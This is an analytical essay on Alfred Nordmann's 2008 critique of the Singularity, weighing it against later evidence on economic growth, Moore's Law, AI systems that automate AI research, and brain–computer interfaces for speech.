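# Alfred Nordmann's "Singular Simplicity" (2008) and how its case against the Singularity has held up

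## The essay, its author and the Singularity debate of 2008

Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* is a four-page essay against the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. It appeared in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, as part of a special report on the subject. Nordmann, a philosopher, accused "singularitarians", the people who expect this event and build arguments on it, of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and irresponsibility. By then the idea was the subject of best-selling books, an annual conference at Stanford and a forthcoming film. It also had at least three meanings, so an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

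### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician I. J. Good made the oldest full argument for the Singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires only one machine that is good enough at designing machines, and does not depend on a historical trend. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

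Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. He based the forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his colleagues believed, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start.

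Vinge thought that Good had described runaway machine intelligence without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that people's existing models of the world would stop working. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate.

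Most readers in 2008 would have known the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it irreversibly transforms human life. His case rests on exponential curves. In his models the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twentieth century amounts to about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will amount to about 20,000. Kurzweil (2001) had already described the mechanism in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, and when one method runs out, another takes over and the curve continues. He counted Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as only the fifth such method in computing.

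Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from a calculation that the forecasting group AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It assumes that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy hardware that performs 10¹⁷ computations per second, and that the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is enough for 10⁹ purchases of $1,000, so one year's new hardware will perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy that much computing power, and a year's production will be a billion times the human total. Kurzweil places the Singularity at this point, but the date is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. AI Impacts could see no clear reason why the disruption should require a factor of a billion when machines reach parity more than a decade earlier. Kurzweil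 also expected brain science to deliver the software in time, since the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, but he never compared that pace with the pace of hardware.

### Three ideas under one name

In September 2007, nine months before Nordmann's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pulled these arguments apart. His post "Three Major Singularity Schools", for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

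- **Accelerating change** (Kurzweil). Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster than it used to be and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and forecasters can date the arrival of artificial intelligence with fair precision.
- **Event horizon** (Vinge). Minds smarter than ours will produce a future that differs in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, predicting what such a mind will do takes a mind at least as smart, so nobody can predict anything beyond that point.
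- **Intelligence explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

An intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement sets off more than one other on average. If each sets off 0.9 others, the total comes to about ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. At 1.1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until physical constraints stop it.

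Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. The same forecast also assumes that progress stays on the old curve after machines take over the design work, which an intelligence explosion rules out. Kurzweil doesn't fit neatly into one school. In 2001 he credited both Good and Vinge and imagined scientists who redesign their own minds to think faster, but he denied that the event horizon hides everything beyond it. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, still uses the three-way division.

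The division is essential to judging Nordmann's case. Evidence that progress is slowing, or that Moore's Law is ending, counts heavily against accelerating change. It also weakens Vinge's date, which he based on hardware progress, but it weakens Good's argument much less. Slow hardware might postpone an intelligence explosion, but one could still follow a century of stagnation if somebody built even one machine that was good enough at designing machines.

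### The special report

Glenn Zorpette explained the magazine's reasons for the special report in its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He thought the science press was credulous and the Singularity debate was "too rarely a real argument", with far too much attention to escaping death. So the editors invited half a dozen people who had done notable work on the subjects involved, most of whom had never publicly embraced or rejected the Singularity. Zorpette himself took a side, writing that "we all know it's wrong" about Kurzweil's conclusion that some people already alive will live indefinitely. But he also called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer, and he thought it was a matter of time before consciousness was re-created in a machine. He objected to the timetable and to the hope of uploading oneself before dying.

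The one-line summaries in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), an announcement on a nanotechnology news site, suggest that the contributors disagreed widely. The economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen to human work if machines with only human-level intellect became cheap enough. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that machines can one day be conscious, and proposed a way to tell. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected people and machines to grow more alike. The physicist Richard Jones argued that the tiny robots supposed to repair our bodies would violate physical law. John Horgan, a science writer, stressed how little anyone understands the brain, while Sally Adee reported on an effort to map it in enough detail to copy it. Vinge came last, answering the sceptics and listing signs to watch for. Kurzweil, whose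 book and film Zorpette mocked, did not contribute.

Zorpette presented Nordmann, Jones and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold as the three who would show where singularitarian visions are "myopic". Jones and Arnold knew particular technologies, while Nordmann examined the reasoning. Zorpette and Nordmann started from different definitions of the Singularity, though someone reading both pieces might not have noticed. Zorpette's introduction uses Good's idea, in which the Singularity starts shortly after engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, which then produces smarter machines within weeks or days. Nordmann opens with Kurzweil's idea, telling readers to follow exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion.

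### Nordmann's route to the subject

Nordmann came to the Singularity from the study of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. According to his *Curriculum vitae* (2023), he received his doctorate in Hamburg in 1986, after two years at Columbia University as research associate to the sociologist of science Robert K. Merton. He taught at the University of South Carolina and then held a chair in philosophy at the Technical University of Darmstadt from 2002 to 2022. His earlier books are about Ludwig Wittgenstein and the physicist Heinrich Hertz. From about 2003 he wrote steadily about nanotechnology, including what its promoters promised and how they pictured the world.

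Nordmann took part in the policy debate in 2004 as rapporteur, the member who drafts the text, for a European expert group whose report was titled *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*. Two years earlier, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce had issued *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which Nordmann quotes in the essay as an example of wild extrapolation. Despite their similar titles, the two reports differ in outlook. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) refers readers to the European report for a distinction between engineering *for* the body and mind and engineering *of* them. A lever, a pair of glasses or a railway lets limited people do more in the world. The enhancement technologies then under debate would remove the limits themselves, and Nordmann doubted that any such technology was coming.

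*If and Then* is the scholarly paper behind Nordmann's magazine essay. It grew out of a talk at an Oxford conference on life extension and enhancement in March 2006, and it contains both of the technical examples he reused in IEEE Spectrum. Nordmann names and quotes his opponents in the sixteen-page paper, but he names no singularitarian in the essay.

### The argument, step by step

Nordmann proceeds in this order:

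1. Progress has not sped up. Nordmann, born in 1956, believes he has seen less of it than his parents, let alone his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. He grants that the information age and the birth-control pill changed a great deal.
2. The usual evidence for acceleration is a chart of productivity that climbs very gently until about 1750 and then shoots up. Nordmann puts the upturn down to capitalism. New markets and a finer division of labour make an economy grow, and he refuses to equate that growth with technological progress.
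3. Even if innovation has accelerated, the line to the Singularity only extends an existing pattern. Chip makers themselves expect Moore's Law to meet physical limits. Singularitarians extend it indefinitely, and then apply the same curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences.
4. Two examples show the borrowed curve at work: brain–machine interfaces, which turn brain signals into text or commands, and the "lab on a chip", which runs many tests on a drop of blood.
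5. Forecasts of this kind have a moral cost, because they divert public debate from the problems that technology is causing already.
6. People believe the story partly because it is simple and optimistic, but those attractions are old. What is new, in Nordmann's view, is that experts in large cross-disciplinary projects have to take one another's claims on trust, and so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes."
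7. Where trust has become a virtue even among scientists, nobody has much incentive to challenge outrageous claims or to hold singularitarians to account.

These steps are less tightly linked than Nordmann's brisk prose makes them seem. Proof that progress has accelerated would answer the comparison with the grandmother but not the complaint about extrapolation, which Nordmann makes even if acceleration is granted. The moral charge does depend on the forecasts being wrong, or at least on the predicted events being far off, because preparing for something that is about to happen is not a diversion. The account of trust among experts explains why people might believe in the Singularity but does not show that they are mistaken. Nordmann mentions self-improving machines only once, near the start, where he reports the view that machines will become conscious "and then perfect themselves". One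 reader complained within days of publication that he never returned to them.

Much of what Nordmann dislikes is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to it. He never uses the phrase in the essay, but the charge is implicit in his remark that Moore's Law predicted the development of chips so well partly because it "molded that development," as manufacturers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to meet it. If that is right, the trend resulted from a long series of decisions, and different decisions could change it.

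In *If and Then*, Nordmann faults a Guardian article on human enhancement for presenting future technology as an "irresistible force of nature", when investment and culture help determine which technologies arrive. James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos rejects technological determinism and wants the public to shape technology, but Nordmann points out that he still writes of enhancement moving from science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace as if this were certain. Nordmann also argues that Moore's Law works as a road map for one industry but misleads when people take it for "a universal law of nature and history".

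Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government on Earth understood the threat and feared it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids it lets someone else get there first. Vinge looks like an easier target here than Wilsdon, but his argument is about how people and states behave, and pointing out that chip makers chose to follow Moore's Law does not answer it.

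Nordmann criticizes pessimists as well as optimists. He complains in the essay that the idea of the Singularity is popular "among enthusiasts and doomsayers alike", and Vinge, who listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes, could be counted as either. Nordmann groups the two camps together because, as he argues in the 2007 paper, people who denounce an imagined future with moral outrage still treat it as something that is coming, and so lend it the same credibility as those who can't wait for it.

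## Slowing progress, Moore's Law and the rise of AI

Nordmann based his case that progress has slowed on a comparison of his grandmother's life with his own. She owned one of the first cars in her neighbourhood in 1924, and during her lifetime child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. He contrasted these changes with the Moon landings, "with little to come of it", and with biotechnology and nanotechnology, which he said had not yet affected his life at all. He acknowledged that medicine had improved, particularly for people near the end of their lives, but wrote that illness and death from cancer and stroke "continue practically unabated, even in developed countries."

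A reader named E. Koreman replied in 2009 that the claim about cancer was "simply wrong" and told him to look up the figures. The US National Center for Health Statistics publishes death rates adjusted for age, which removes the effect of an ageing population. Rounded, per 100,000 Americans, they are:

| Year | Cancer | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 194 | 178 |
| 1990 | 216 | 65 |
| 2008 | 175 | 41 |
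| 2023 | 142 | 39 |

Nordmann was badly wrong about stroke, at least for the United States, where the death rate had fallen by more than three-quarters since he was four. He was closer on cancer. The cancer death rate rose until about 1991, and in 2008 it was only a tenth lower than in 1960. He could fairly say that little had changed over his lifetime, though he had missed seventeen years of decline. Since 2008 the cancer death rate has dropped by another fifth, while the stroke death rate has hardly changed.

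Other readers attacked the comparison itself. One, who signed as JS, pointed out that most of the fall in child mortality came from plumbing and sewers, before antibiotics arrived. This weakens Nordmann's list more than his conclusion, since the sewers belong to his grandmother's era too. Stephen Meadows thought a middle-class Western life was the wrong sample when India and China were going from farms to iPhones in a single generation. Gunome made the good point that nobody can tell at the time which inventions will matter, so hindsight always favors the older life. In June 2008, for example, few people would have put graphics chips for video games on a list of great inventions.

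Economists have since made Nordmann's case better than he did. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) measures progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of more labour, better-educated labour and more capital. In the United States, this growth was only about a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970, even counting a revival around the turn of the century. Gordon's "special century" of 1870 to 1970 nearly matches the lifetime of the grandmother in Nordmann's essay.

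Gordon's measure also partly addresses Nordmann's complaint that the productivity curve was due to capitalism, but the remainder still includes gains from better-organized markets as well as from better machines. And the appeal to capitalism doesn't obviously help Nordmann. If the pursuit of profit bent the curve upward after 1750, it also pays for new technology, and Moore's Law is his own example of an industry doing that.

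In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing growth by the research effort behind it. They found that productivity across the US economy had fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s, halving roughly every thirteen years. Growth continued because the country kept adding researchers. In Kurzweil's account, by contrast, each advance makes the next one come faster.

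AI has not visibly ended the slowdown. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. These gains came from spending, and he called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found small effects so far and traced most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI, though they think large and lasting effects are likely. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that a Stanford scholar is more optimistic. He believes that firms have reached the rising part of a "J-curve", in which a new technology first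 lowers their output while they learn to use it and raises it later. One good year is weak evidence for that, but if productivity does follow a J-curve, strong figures could still come after today's weak ones.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, replied to Nordmann in *What Singularity?*. It agreed that a middle-class family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does today. It blamed the slowdown on people who believe they are saving the planet by stopping new technology, and who find consumer products and nuclear power the easiest to attack. The Institute argued that science had kept advancing, so a bolder society could draw on half a century of "pent-up knowledge" and make huge advances almost overnight.

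Some of the Institute's examples are poor. Physicists worked out quantum electrodynamics in the late 1940s, before Nordmann was born, and nobody had mapped the human brain. But the Institute also named computing as a field that had advanced fast because nobody opposed it, and the next big advance came in computing. In its reply, the Institute also conceded more than it may have intended. If public opposition can hold a technology back for fifty years, then technology does not develop by its own logic, and Nordmann is right to reject determinism.

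### Chips after 2008

Koreman rejected Nordmann's idea that the industry's own road map had helped to keep Moore's Law on course, arguing that business plans could not have kept the trend so steady for decades while the economy fluctuated. Research by Bloom and colleagues favours Nordmann's view. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the industry kept the trend steady by spending more and more on research. But money and a plan are not enough, since Intel had both and still took about five years, instead of the usual two or so, to get from its 14-nanometre chips to mass production of the next generation.

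The physical limits that Nordmann expected arrived piecemeal. By about 2005, shrinking a transistor no longer cut its power use in proportion, so faster chips overheated, and clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles per second ever since. Transistor counts kept growing. Nvidia's largest graphics chip in June 2008, the month of the essay, had 1.4 billion transistors, and the one it announced in March 2024 had 208 billion, a doubling every 2.2 years. Part of that gain comes from joining two pieces of silicon in the newer product. For a single piece, the doubling time is about two and a half years. Moore's Law has slowed, but the "day of reckoning" that many in the industry feared in 2008 did not come in the following fifteen years.

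AI could advance without faster individual processors because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, work that many processors can share. Carollo and colleagues describe single training runs that use tens of thousands of connected graphics chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Over fourteen years, fourfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by more than 250 million, compared with 128 for doubling every two years. Most of the difference came from chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, from using far more of them, and from running them for longer. In addition to this growth in computation, better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, according to an estimate cited by Carollo and colleagues.

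All this is expensive. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Furman puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP, which already exceeds the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* covers the work of the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who projects a total of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom.

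These sums support Nordmann's view that people make such trends and could stop making them. Wachter and Wachter point out that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, and Furman warns that losing the stock-market gains could erase much of the growth the boom has produced. A trend that depends on share prices is hard to explain through technological determinism.

But Nordmann's point is weaker as a reason to expect the trend to end. When clock speeds stalled, firms moved to another way to get more computation, much as Kurzweil had said they would, and investors paid for it. The trend was not fragile just because it depended on their decisions. None of this weakens Nordmann's separate warning against extrapolating from computing to biology or brain interfaces, since cheaper computation does not explain how a cell works.

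### Hanson's argument from growth

The most important reply to the essay is a two-sentence comment that the economist Robin Hanson made on 2 June 2008. He wrote that Nordmann "reasonably" questioned whether progress had accelerated over the last century, and whether Moore's Law would go on forever or apply to other technologies, but that there were still reasons to expect a singularity "that are not based on these claims."

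Hanson was referring to *Economics Of The Singularity*, his own article in the special report. There he made the same concession, that figures for world output since 1950 "offer little support" for recent acceleration. He looked instead at how long the economy took to double in each era of human history, using population as a substitute for output in the earliest one.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
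|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | n/a |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

In Hanson's account, growth was fairly steady within each era, then jumped to a new rate in less time than the old economy took to double. Great inventions such as writing and the computer did not cause a jump. If another jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson wrote that the economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but dividing the fifteen-year doubling time by his factors gives three weeks to three months. The difference hardly matters to the argument, because either figure would make a year of growth larger than any in recorded history.

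The second half of the article explains what could cause such a jump. Improving one sector cannot cause it, because each sector is a small part of a modern economy and the returns diminish. Hanson thought that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of US GDP. Human labour is different, since wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, even without being more intelligent, firms could produce new workers much faster than parents and schools do, at a cost that falls as quickly as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on computers, so they would improve even faster.

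Nordmann could answer that this is also extrapolation, and from only two jumps, one of which Hanson reconstructed from rough population estimates. Hanson agreed that it would be foolish to be confident that such patterns will continue, but thought it also foolish to ignore them. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the magazine had made his opening too bold. His last draft said that a great discontinuity "may" come, while the printed version said he expected one. The economic half of his argument is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what machines can do rather than on a historical pattern.

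Hanson was probably wrong about how human-level machine intelligence would be achieved. He thought the best chance of achieving it within a century was to scan a brain in fine detail and simulate it. The economist Arnold Kling (2008) objected that a simulated brain could not catch a baseball without having lived in the body that learned how. Neither man was discussing the training of large neural networks on text and other data, the method that has since made the most progress. But Hanson's growth forecast requires only that human-level machines be built, by whatever method.

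Hanson's forecast has not come true so far. In Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman expects growth in US labour productivity to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5 percent, output per hour doubles in 28 years. He also estimates that only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. The economy does not yet provide evidence for Hanson's forecast, but these figures do not refute it, because he expected the jump only once machines could do most of the important mental work.

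### AI that works on AI

Babua, the reader who complained on 4 June 2008 that Nordmann never came back to self-improving machines, agreed that Moore's Law will reach a physical limit but asked "what if that limit is more than enough" for a machine that improves itself. TomC added in 2009 that a history of accelerating technology would support the idea of a singularity but isn't necessary for it. Both were restating Good's argument. Nordmann could have answered it by arguing that such a machine is impossible or that its improvements would soon peter out, but he didn't.

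In 2008 that omission was understandable, because no machine did useful research on its own. By 2026 this had changed. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research in general. Mathematics suits AI because others can check a proof. Research on AI itself is messier, and two leading developers have published measurements of how much of it their systems do.

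Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure. Also in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

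A second OpenAI study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, found that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI had already warned in September that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity.

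The best outside evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

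There are good reasons for caution about the number. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It linked the change to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

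Even a real doubling would not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion, which requires the speed-up to keep producing further speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated that if it did, superintelligence would follow within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, called this the "naive extrapolation". It is the kind of inference Nordmann warned against, but unlike Kurzweil's curves, it has a mechanism behind it that researchers can measure.

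In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) divided that mechanism into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thought the METR findings showed the first stage to be much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because experiments require computing power as well as labour. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from helping much at all, but a shortage could still limit research later. Davidson considered an explosion "far from inevitable".

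At the third stage, the finding by Bloom and colleagues becomes a problem for the singularitarians. If each advance in AI takes more research than the one before, AI labour has to grow faster than the difficulty. Davidson took the recent speed-up as a little evidence that effort produces more progress than he had assumed. But Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period that METR studied, so it is unclear from the figures whether the loop would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

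## Two forecasts Nordmann mocked: brain interfaces and blood tests

Nordmann backed his complaint about extrapolation with two examples. The first is the most testable passage in the essay because it gives numbers and a date. In 2002, he wrote, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain–machine interface. By 2006 they could send 40, which he counted as five letters. If progress continued at that rate, "the argument goes", brain-to-computer communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

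### The source of the 2020 forecast

Nordmann doesn't say in the essay whose argument this was, but in his 2007 paper he quotes it from the unpublished draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain interfaces. The minutes describe 40 bits a minute as much too slow for practical use and add that, if progress continued at about the same pace, interfaces "might" match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann acknowledged in 2007 that the minutes neither asserted that the trend would hold nor questioned it. He left that out of the essay and changed "might" to "will". This was an odd slip, since his 2007 paper criticizes people who begin a sentence with a possibility and end it with a certainty.

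Nordmann took his other evidence from the US government's 2002 report *Converging Technologies*, edited by Roco and Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation. According to the essay, the report predicts that "such methods" as brain interfaces could sometimes replace spoken language when speed matters. But the longer quotation in the 2007 paper shows that the subject of that sentence was "visual communication" and that it doesn't mention brain interfaces.

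So Nordmann's example of singularitarian reasoning comes from a research workshop and a government report. He knew this, and wrote that the forecast "isn't just the breathless cant of a true believer". The two documents suggest that respectable institutions had picked up the habit of extrapolating, but they don't show that singularitarians had made this forecast.

The date is also hard to get from the workshop's own numbers. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. With five letters to a word and Nordmann's eight bits to a letter, that is 6,400 bits a minute. (Eight bits is generous, since choosing one of 26 letters takes fewer than five, but a smaller number would barely move the dates below.) Starting from 40 bits a minute in 2006:

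| Assumed growth | Bits a minute in 2020 | Reaches the speed of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Twentyfold every four years | 1.4 million | late 2012 |
| 9.5 more bits each year | 173 | about 2675 |
| Doubling every two years | 5,120 | late 2020 |

The first row, 40 × 20^(14/4), is what "a similar rate of progress" would mean on an exponential curve. The second continues the same two measurements in a straight line and gives about four words a minute in 2020. Of these three rows, only the third, which follows the pace of Moore's Law, produces the workshop's date.

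The minutes, as Nordmann quotes them, contain no calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. But he suspected in 2007 that the workshop was implicitly using Moore's Law as its standard, and the arithmetic fits his suspicion better than he seems to have noticed. The measurements imply a doubling every eleven months, so if the workshop did use Moore's Law, it replaced the trend in its own data with one from another industry.

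### From spelling to speech

By 2020 the forecast had clearly failed. Until then, people with implants communicated by steering a cursor or clicking to pick letters on a screen. The review *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes one participant who typed 27 correct characters a minute and another, with a fully implanted device, who averaged 2 letters a minute. Even the best result I know of from that period, by a participant in a 2017 trial, was only 39 characters a minute, or about eight words, a twentieth of the speed of speech.

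In March 2020, Joseph Makin and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, came closer by decoding whole sentences at normal speaking speed, with as few as 3 percent of the words wrong. But their four participants read aloud from fixed sets of 30 to 50 sentences, whereas the workshop's forecast concerned people who couldn't speak at all.

Progress for those people came when researchers switched from having them pick letters to decoding the movements they were trying to make. The new systems first decoded attempted handwriting, then attempted speech. Each row of the table describes one participant, and the last three rows describe the same man.

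| Year | What the person attempted | Words a minute | Errors | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Handwriting | 18 | 6% of letters | Unrestricted |
| 2021 | Speech | 15 | 26% of words | 50 words |
| 2023 | Speech | 62 | 24% of words | 125,000 words |
| 2023 | Speech | 78 | 26% of words | 1,024 words |
| 2024 | Speech | 32 | 2.5% of words | 125,000 words |
| 2026 | Speech, aloud | 31 | under 1% of words | 125,000 words |
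| 2026 | Speech, silent | 50 | 3.5% of words | 125,000 words |

*Towards Predictive Communication* describes the handwriting decoder, which produced 90 characters a minute, with errors cut to about 1 percent by autocorrection. In 2023, Pat Bennett, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, reached 62 words a minute. Stanford Medicine (2023) reported that this was more than three times the previous record. About one word in four was wrong, too many for comfortable conversation. Most progress since then has been in accuracy.

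*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. He produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute and kept a full-time job. His other methods, a head-controlled mouse and an expert interpreter, gave him fewer than seven words a minute.

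His everyday accuracy was lower than his test scores. He rated 53 percent of his sentences as completely correct and corrected another 13 percent himself, while 26 percent were mostly correct. Some of the "mostly correct" sentences contained serious mistakes, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The system reached its best accuracy, 99 percent, at about 31 words a minute, which was below its top speed.

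Other groups have gone faster on easier tasks. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that a 2025 system for turning brain signals into a synthetic voice with about a second's delay reached 90.9 words a minute, but only on 50 set phrases. With a 1,024-word vocabulary, it reached 47.5 words a minute, and each test sentence had appeared about seven times in the training data. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), Yang, Duan and colleagues decline to pool such scores because the tasks differ so much.

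In November 2026 a Shanghai team announced a Mandarin decoder that handles about 80 characters a minute when the patient attempts to speak aloud and 110 when she speaks silently. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports accuracies above 95 percent for attempts aloud and above 90 percent for silent speech. A second implant picks up the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. The same month, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) covered work at the University of California, Davis, in which a former singer with ALS sang a musical scale through her implant.

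Most of these systems need wires through the skull. The man in the home study also needed a cart of computers and about twenty minutes of setup each day. A fully implanted device may remove some of that burden. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that its first participant had used one to hold a phone conversation with her grandchildren.

### Did the decoders answer his doubts?

Nordmann doubted the forecast for two reasons. Sending each bit took great concentration, far more than speaking does. And scientists would have to know much more about how particular thoughts relate to brain processes to turn a brain–machine interface into what he called a "true mind-machine-interface".

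The first problem was real, and researchers largely solved it by choosing a better task. Picking letters with a cursor is an unfamiliar skill, but most people who lose their speech have talked for decades. The man in the home study eventually stopped trying to make sound and only moved his face, which he found easier, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. He could use the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch. Fatigue still affected his accuracy, but Card and colleagues did not measure this systematically.

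His cursor carried 2.9 bits a second, or 174 a minute, almost exactly what the straight line from 2002 and 2006 gives for 2020. That is four to seven words a minute, depending on how many bits one allows for a letter. Because the cursor used the same electrodes, much of the difference between that and 56 words a minute comes from the change of task.

Researchers got around the second problem without working out what a thought is or where the brain keeps it. In the home system, 256 electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds the man is trying to make. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words, and a larger one reranks the candidates when he finishes the sentence. The network learned to match signals to sounds from sentences whose text the researchers already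 knew.

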